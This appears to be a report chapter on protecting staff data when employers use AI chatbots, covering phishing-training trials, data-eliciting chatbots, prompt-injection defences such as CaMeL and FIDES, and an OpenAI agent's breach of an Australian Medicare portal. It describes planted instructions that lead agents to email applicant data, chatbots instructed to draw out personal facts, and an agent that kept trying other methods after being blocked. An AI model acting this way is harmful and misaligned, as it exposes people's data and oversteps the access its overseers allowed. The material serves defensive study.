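For the first aim, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, guidance from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, says staff should put only public information into prompts for commercial language models, especially those offered as public online services. This rule is easy to teach and remember, but an HR officer who followed it could not use these models for most of the job.

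### What staff put into chatbots

There is little reliable data on how often employees give chatbots personal data. Bellemans and colleagues say that nearly 10 per cent of workplace prompts contain confidential data, citing a February 2025 article in CSO Online, a trade publication. They do not say who counted the prompts, how many there were or what qualified as confidential. Their examples include source code and financial records, so the share with personal data could be much lower. Companies that can see what employees type, and so can count prompts, often sell software to monitor or block them. The figure may therefore come from a vendor, and employers should treat it as a rough estimate.

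Bellemans and colleagues also cite a 2024 report in Infosecurity Magazine, in which a fifth of chief information security officers said staff had leaked data through generative AI. This is a share of officers, so it can't be compared with a share of prompts, and it covers only leaks the officers knew about.

Public collections of conversations show what people disclose, but not how often they do so at work. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) summarises two analyses of such collections. One found medical records and payslips, and the other found many details about health, relationships and personal preferences. Some of the details may be false, because the conversations alone do not show whether users were telling the truth.

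A share of prompts also does not measure how much data each prompt contains. The New South Wales breach involved a single spreadsheet, which might count as one prompt, but it affected 2,031 people.

### The San Diego phishing trial

The best evidence on security training comes from studies of phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Between January and October 2023, the organisation sent each employee one simulated phishing email in each of eight months. Anyone who clicked on the link failed the test.

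The organisation had randomly assigned employees to five groups. After a failure, employees in four of the groups saw training material, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise. The material was either general or based on the email they had just received. The control group saw only an error page.

The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. After adjusting for factors such as which emails people received, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of failure by 9.5 per cent. The subject of the email affected the failure rate far more than training did.

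| Subject of the email | Control group | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

*Share of employees who clicked on the link, for four of the ten emails.*

The training had a small effect partly because it reached only people who had just failed a test, typically about a tenth of employees each time. Those who passed one test could still fail another, and 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once over the eight months. Most of those who received training also ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent.

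People who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of failing later than people who received one but did not finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but employees who completed a page of advice showed no such improvement, which suggests that carefulness is not the whole explanation. Employees who completed several pages of advice did worse later, but only people who kept failing could complete several.

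The organisation also required a yearly course with videos and quizzes. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked phishing links. Without a group that had never taken the course, the comparison could have missed a benefit that lasts for years. But the result suggests that repeating the course every year adds little protection against phishing.

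### Reminders, reports and a more favourable result

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that training employees after a failed phishing test did not make them more resistant to phishing, and in some cases seemed to make them more susceptible.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later field study by Lain and others, found that training did help, but attributed the benefit to the reminder that phishing exists. Employees rarely read the training material. Ho and colleagues note in their review of the study that people who received training did no better than people who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures. The study concludes that even the most susceptible employees fall for phishing more from inattention than from lack of knowledge.

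*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much larger benefit, a 52 per cent fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of regular simulations with immediate feedback. But this is mainly a change over time, and click rates can change for reasons other than training. In the same study, they fell during the summer holidays, when many employees ignored their email or opened it only after returning. The choice of test email can also make a comparison over time badly misleading. Based on the San Diego results, if a company tested its staff first with the holiday-policy email and later with the login email, the overall failure rate would fall from 30.8 to 1.9 per cent, an apparent improvement of 94 per cent without any training.

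### AI-written messages and the limits of phishing evidence

CERT-EU warns that generative AI lets attackers tailor messages to individuals and imitate voices and faces. The San Diego trial cannot show whether this makes training less effective, because it compared groups with different training, not emails written by people and by AI. Lain and colleagues' 2021 experiment ended before ChatGPT existed. But the holiday-policy email shows that a message about working life can be very effective, and AI makes such messages easy to write for each company or employee. Advice to look for spelling mistakes is therefore likely to become less useful, while calling a colleague on a known number works however convincing the message is.

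Phishing results are weak evidence about what people paste into chatbots. Employees usually gain nothing by clicking on an attacker's email, but pasting a personnel file into a chatbot is their own idea and often saves them time. Training that makes people suspicious of strangers may not change this. However, "don't paste staff records here" is a much clearer instruction than "spot the fake email", so training could work better for chatbots than for phishing.

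The findings about attention probably do apply here. An employee hurrying to finish a letter is unlikely to think of a course from last spring. A warning at the moment of pasting would reach everyone about to make the mistake, whereas the San Diego training reached only people who had already made it.

### Chatbots that draw out personal facts

A chatbot can also be the deceiver. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 502 people, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT before. Each person talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available models with four sets of standing instructions. One set was harmless. The others made the chatbot ask for personal data in different ways:

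- The direct version simply asked.
- The helpful version answered the user's question first and then asked.
- The sympathetic version also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

All three collected significantly more personal data than the harmless version. The direct and helpful versions collected the most, but participants expressed discomfort in 34 per cent of conversations with the direct version and 19 per cent with the helpful one. Some invented a name or gave only an age range. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, 33 of whom had talked to one of these two versions.

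The sympathetic version collected less personal data, but the data was probably more accurate. Nobody reported discomfort with it, participants trusted it about as much as the harmless chatbot, and one said it was like chatting with a friend. An attacker who wants true facts might therefore prefer this version.

The researchers also tried a form that invited people to share personal data in return for a more personalised conversation. Only 24 per cent disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90 per cent of those who talked to the data-seeking chatbots. People may find it easier to refuse a request when it looks like data collection. The form also differed from the chatbots in that it came before the conversation and was explicitly voluntary.

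The most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country, which are less sensitive than a diagnosis or a salary. Participants were also paid volunteers in a university study, who might be more open than employees using an unfamiliar app. But the attack requires little skill, because one set of written instructions can turn an ordinary model into a chatbot that tries to collect personal data. Anyone can publish such a chatbot through services that host custom chatbots.

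An employee upset about a disciplinary hearing might tell a friendly "career coach" chatbot things they would never write on a form, including facts about colleagues. Training could teach people that they can't tell from a chatbot's sympathetic tone who will read the conversation.

### Helping people disclose less

Zhan and colleagues recommend such training but do not want to leave all the responsibility to users, who have limited time and attention to weigh every disclosure. They also suggest warnings that show people what they are revealing, and tools that stop personal data before it reaches the chatbot. They did not test any of these measures.

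These results are mixed on whether warnings would work. People disclosed less on a form that made the request obvious, so a message such as "This chatbot has now asked for your age, employer and home town" might make users stop sharing data. But participants noticed that the direct chatbot asked for too much and still gave it more data than they gave the sympathetic one. Some lied to protect themselves, which does not help an HR officer who needs accurate advice about a real case.

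A tool that suggests safer wording may be more useful than one that only warns. Using the redaction methods described earlier, it could offer to replace "Joan Birtles, our only forklift trainer in Hull" with "an employee". A fair trial would randomly assign staff to get no help, a warning or a suggested rewrite. It would then compare how much personal data they sent and whether the chatbot's answers were good enough, because people will probably switch off a tool that makes the answers much worse.

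### The AI-literacy duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems, or use them in their work, to address their staff's AI literacy. The duty took effect on 2 February 2025 and originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty from 27 July 2026. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. According to the regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the new version an obligation of means, which requires a company to make an effort but not to achieve a set result. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) likewise notes that employers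 need not bring each member of staff up to a set standard.

The AI literacy duty is still compulsory. According to Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* (2025), national market surveillance authorities supervise and enforce it from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written for the stricter version of the duty, warns that just asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough. The think tank interface argues that the softer wording still leaves "AI literacy" poorly defined in practice, and notes that companies using high-risk systems have a separate duty to train the people who operate them.

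Even under the original wording, companies did not have to measure what employees knew about AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As*. An employer could therefore probably meet the duty by running a sensible course, without checking whether staff then pasted fewer personnel records into chatbots.

### Training, approved tools and technical blocks

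A ban on pasting personal data into AI tools leaves employees to do the same work without help. CERT-EU therefore combines training with approved services, data masking and logs of AI use. For example, the European Commission approved a Microsoft-hosted version of OpenAI's models for sensitive but unclassified data. The prompts stay in the EU, and the provider does not train models on them. The Commission also runs its own service, GPT@EC, on local infrastructure.

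Approving a tool lets the employer choose the provider and negotiate the terms. It also simplifies training, because "use this tool for staff records" is easier to follow than a list of details staff must not enter. It does not prevent disclosure, since an outside provider may still receive the data.

Technical blocks can prevent more disclosures than training, but people can get around them. Suppose staff would otherwise paste personal data into unapproved chatbots 1,000 times a month. A course that reduced this by a tenth, roughly the relative effect of the San Diego training, would leave 900 cases. A block that caught 80 per cent would leave 200. But if employees retyped 30 per cent of the blocked requests on their own phones, they would add 240 disclosures that the company could not see, for a total of 440. An approved tool gives staff less reason to do this, and they can learn about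 the tool in training.

These numbers are invented, except for the effect of the course, which was measured on a different kind of behaviour. They still illustrate why an employer choosing between a course and a block should not rely only on the company's own logs, which would miss the 240 cases on phones.

Training serves a different purpose for builders and administrators because one person's mistake can expose everyone's files. None of the phishing trials tested whether training helps administrators set permissions correctly. Safe default settings would protect the company even if an administrator forgot the training, but someone still has to know when a default is wrong for an HR department.

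### What to measure instead of course completion

Course completion shows only that people reached the end. In their talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff and Mirian (2025), two of the San Diego researchers, urge organisations always to measure security outcomes. They also question whether the vendors that sell training should collect and analyse the results.

The most useful outcomes to measure for disclosure to chatbots are how often staff send personal data to tools that should not receive it and how many people are affected. The number of people matters because a company could halve its incidents and still expose more people's data if one incident involved a file on 2,000 employees.

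A company can introduce training in randomly chosen departments first and compare them with the rest, which helps distinguish the effect of the training from that of a new chatbot or a quiet month. If 10 per cent of prompts contain confidential data and training reduces this to 9 per cent, the company would need about 13,500 prompts in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need more in practice, because prompts from the same person or department tend to be alike.

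Measurement creates a privacy risk because a store of employees' prompts is another collection of personal data. The company could have a detector record only the type of data, the number of people and the tool, and then delete the text. The company would have to check the detector's error rate in each group, because training might teach people to write in ways that the detector misses.

Employers should also measure how quickly people report mistakes, because a prompt report of a mistaken upload could give the company time to ask the provider to delete the file. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails let a large company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with an acceptable workload, and that staff kept reporting over long periods. Employees are more likely to admit a mistake if they do not expect punishment. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their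 phishing test results would not affect their jobs, and an employer could make the same promise about honest reports.

To measure the effect of administrators' training, a red team can count the files that an ordinary employee can reach through the chatbot but doesn't need, before the training and again some months later.

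## Combining the defences in one system

Before an employer launches its HR chatbot, it must decide which protections to build first and which test results would stop the launch. Research offers little help with combining privacy measures. Bellemans and colleagues review work by Al-Momani and others, who tried three published methods for choosing countermeasures on a robotaxi service and found none of them adequate. One threat often needed several measures, but the methods treated each threat separately and did not account for the new threats that a measure can create. In the HR chatbot, for example, the logs that help a blue team detect leaks themselves contain personal data.

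The same line of research suggests collecting less data first, then separating, blurring and hiding what remains. This order puts measures that barely affect usefulness ahead of those that need a lot of computing power. Bellemans and colleagues point out that it does not work for facts the model invents, which the company has to look for during testing and deal with when someone complains.

### A launch plan for the HR chatbot

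In this example, the employer rents a model, builds the chatbot itself and wants to connect it to personnel documents and the department's mailbox. The limits in the last column are proposals for this example, not an industry standard.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence to demand | Result that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect less | HR department, application builder | A list of every type of data the chatbot uses and the task that needs it | Data that no task needs |
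| 2. Limit access | Application builder, administrators | Searches from test accounts for each kind of employee | A test account reaches a record it has no right to see |
| 3. Redact | Employer | The share of real messages, in each language, that leave without an unnecessary identifier | A share below the limit set in advance |
| 4. Choose a hardened model | Application builder, with results from the developer | Success rates of adaptive attacks after one, ten and 100 tries, and the share of ordinary tasks completed | Results from fixed attacks only |
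| 5. Filter | Application builder | Recall and false alarms on the company's own mail, and a map of every way data can leave | A way out that no rule controls |
| 6. Test | A red team that did not build the chatbot | Attempts to steal canaries from the complete system, and questions that tempt it to invent facts | A canary reaches an outsider or the wrong employee |
| 7. Train staff | Employer | A practice session that mixes disguised thefts with ordinary requests for approval | Officers approve the thefts, and nothing else would block them |
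| 8. Monitor | Blue team | The time between a staged leak and the alarm | Nobody notices the staged leak |
| 9. Respond | A named incident lead, with the provider | A rehearsal of a real breach | The team cannot disconnect the tools or work out whose records left |

Permissions and rules for outgoing requests should work every time, so a single failure should stop the launch. Redaction will never be perfect, so the company needs to choose a limit before it sees the results. If it wants at least 95 per cent of messages to leave with no missed identifiers, people could check 59 messages picked at random. If they find no missed identifiers, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it has met the limit.

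An employer that fine-tunes the model on personnel files also needs an extraction audit at step 4. The company should repeat steps 4 to 6 whenever a tool, a filter or the model changes. It should also ask the provider to announce model updates, which it might otherwise miss.

If the red team extracts a canary through the mailbox, the company could still launch a chatbot that only answers questions about company policy, then connect the mailbox once a repaired version passes the same test.

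### Why success rates do not simply multiply

Suppose a detector and a hardened model each stop 90 per cent of attacks, and 1,000 hostile emails arrive. The detector lets 100 through. If its failures are independent of the model's, the model stops 90 of those 100 and ten attacks succeed, or 1 per cent of the original 1,000. If the same emails get past both, all 100 succeed, or 10 per cent.

In general:

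share of attacks that succeed = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the share of attacks that get past the first layer, and *b* is the share of those that also get past the second. Published results usually give the second layer's failure rate against all attacks rather than *b*. If the detector misses 10 per cent of attacks, and the model fails against 10 per cent of all attacks but 60 per cent of those the detector missed, 6 per cent of attacks succeed.

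The detector and the model are likely to fail on the same attacks if they were trained on similar ones. For example, the detector may let through a polite email that presents a theft as payroll procedure, and the model may then follow it. An attacker who can practise will search for emails that get past both, so layers that fail separately on a fixed list of attacks may fail together against a person. A rule that blocks requests to unknown websites should share fewer of these failures, because it does not depend on the email's wording.

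Few studies measure two layers both separately and together. Google's tests of Gemini come close. In the calendar test, the TAP attack succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time against adversarial training alone, 10.8 per cent against a warning alone and 6.2 per cent against both. If the two layers worked independently, the combined rate would be 10.2 per cent, so the combination did slightly better than expected, although the test of the warning alone used an older model. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, when attackers had 200 attempts against the model as it operated a computer, extra safeguards stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

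### CaMeL

Filters and adversarial training make a model harder to deceive, while CaMeL and FIDES limit what happens once someone has deceived it. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on Willison's idea of splitting an agent into two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, which would handle a request to summarise the day's job applications as follows.

1. A planning model reads the officer's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the applications, has each one summarised and displays the result.
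2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summaries. Its developers call it quarantined.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It attaches a tag to every value, recording where the value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the tags with the company's policies, such as a ban on sending home addresses outside the company.

An instruction hidden in an application reaches only the quarantined model. It can falsify the summary, but it cannot add a step that sends out the salary file. The tags are necessary because some programs legitimately send messages. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a split agent without tags, in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the program sends. With tags and checks, the notes stay in the system however the quarantined model behaves.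 An attacker who can see the full text of blocked requests may still learn something from them, so the chatbot should reveal at most which tool it refused to use.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. The success rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which the researchers think may be because the benchmark's attacks are weak. They had switched off CaMeL's policy checks, so these results come only from separating the planning from the reading.

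Agents that use CaMeL complete fewer tasks. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, it lowered scores by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's, so the loss in performance seems to depend heavily on the tasks. Most failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If an applicant writes that the references are in a second attachment, an ordinary agent can decide to open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that tasks whose steps are set out in the untrusted text itself are impossible when planning is separated from that text.

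### How applicants' data leaked between protected agents

If a company divides its HR chatbot into several agents, protecting each one with CaMeL can fail, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarising all job applicants. One agent fetched the fictional applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Another agent sent the messages.

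The first two agents worked correctly, but the coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted everything in that request as it would trust a user, so it messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

The researchers' solution sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the messaging agent's planning model never reads the summary. With this change, none of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded, but scores on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies gaps in the tracking done by CaMeL, the underlying software, including cases where a value keeps its trusted tag even though it depends on something in an untrusted email.

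### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the planning model change its plan as it works. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it is trustworthy. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. If the HR officer and payroll may read a salary record, and the officer and the company's lawyer may read a disciplinary file, only the officer may read a summary of both.

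FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model behind a placeholder. The planning model can pass the placeholder to a tool or ask a quarantined model about the text, for instance whether an applicant has asked for an interview. It can also restrict the answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker almost no room for an instruction. Before any consequential action, ordinary software checks the labels on the data and blocks the action if untrusted text could have influenced the decision or if a recipient has no right to the data.

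In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks, and never against FIDES with the checks on. Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent also made it secure, but it then completed far fewer tasks in three of the four areas.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
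| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

*Share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.*

On average across the four areas, FIDES with checks completed 50 per cent of tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 84 per cent. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, narrowed the gap, raising FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent.

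The finding that no attacks succeeded depends on how the data was labelled. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company does not know in advance where an attack will come from. The researchers also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer, although a false summary of an applicant could do real harm.

### Reducing the cost in usefulness

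Strict checks can block a lot of ordinary work for a small gain in security. In tests of *SPA* (2026), another design that plans before it reads, adding information-flow checks reduced successful attacks from four to zero in 949 cases, but also cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. This was mostly because agents could no longer use information from one tool as input to a more sensitive one. An HR chatbot with such a rule might be unable to reply to an applicant at the address in the application.

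The choice of policy greatly affects how many ordinary tasks agents complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies enforced by the same software. Attacks succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time under FIDES's policy and 0.9 per cent under one based on the origin of each piece of data, against 14.1 per cent with AgentDojo's built-in defence alone. Agents completed 33.2 per cent of ordinary tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5 per cent under the origin-based policy. On these figures, most employers would probably choose the origin-based policy.

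Another way to keep an agent useful is to tell it how to continue after it is blocked, as *APPA* (2026) does. In one comparison, agents using APPA finished 69.2 to 76.7 per cent of tasks without a successful attack, while those using a version of FIDES finished 35.8 to 45.0 per cent. When the researchers removed the suggestions on how to continue, completion in one test fell to 35.0 per cent.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tools to separate agents can also reduce the loss. An HR department could have one agent read applications and another handle salaries, so that an untrusted CV would not restrict payroll work. However, more agents mean more connections to monitor, since three agents can form three pairs and ten can form 45.

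An employer can test access limits without deceiving a model. In the tests for *Bounded Agents* (2026), researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already obeyed. A tester could do the same with a call that emails an invented salary file to an outsider. If the software carries out the call, the limits have failed, however robust the model is. The limits tested in *Bounded Agents* reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed permission.

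### What CaMeL and FIDES leave to other defences

CaMeL and FIDES control which actions untrusted text may influence and where data may go. If the quarantined model runs on a provider's servers, the provider still receives every application, so the company needs to redact unnecessary details. Neither design removes a phone number that a model memorised during fine-tuning or stops an officer from pasting a file into another chatbot.

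CaMeL and FIDES also depend on the other defences. Red teams can search for wrong labels and gaps between agents. Staff training helps administrators write sensible policies and helps officers judge the exceptions the software asks them to approve. A hardened model is less likely to write a false summary, which the checks on tool calls would not catch. Those checks do not depend on recognising an attack, so they offer protection when an email's wording defeats both the detector and the model.

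### The Medicare portal breach

Even a well-protected system needs monitoring and a plan for incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a public website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, an internal model, to look into public spending on medicine. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was blocked repeatedly and tried other methods.

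The agent reached public and non-public files. In a notice quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the site, that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, other personal information or login credentials. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics and that nobody's individual medical data was involved. The government was still investigating when it gave these assurances in September.

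| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
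| 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister tells the public | 97 |

*Dates in Australian time.*

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then took another 29 days to notify the agency. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security said that if OpenAI could not see its own agent doing this in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

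The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that officials were slow to consider the wider consequences because the government had designed its procedures for malicious attackers and was not equipped to recognise a new kind of incident.

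The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, but those safeguards might not have stopped it. The lessons for the HR chatbot concern steps 8 and 9. The employer's contract should give the provider a deadline for reporting incidents and a named person to call. The blue team should review the agent's actions as they happen, and its rehearsal should include a warning that arrives in an ordinary mailbox on a Friday afternoon.

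### Reporting and independent checks in Australia

In response to the breach, PM&C also recommends that the government consider requiring AI developers to report safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases where an AI system misbehaves without a human attacker. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no reporting duty and set no start date.

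Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised mandatory safeguards, a new regulator and independent checks of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Information Age expects legislation in 2027. Independent checks would give an employer better evidence for step 4 than a developer's own system card. These checks would not cover the employer's permissions, filters or labels, so the employer would still need its own dated test results for each version of the chatbot, including the failures it found and repaired.

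Employees also have legal rights over their data, but Bellemans and colleagues warn that they may be unable to use these rights in practice if the system's design does not support them. The employer can check this before launch by submitting a deletion request in the name of an invented employee. A tester would then search the document store, the chatbot's memory, the logs and the table that links redaction labels to real names for any of that employee's data that remains.
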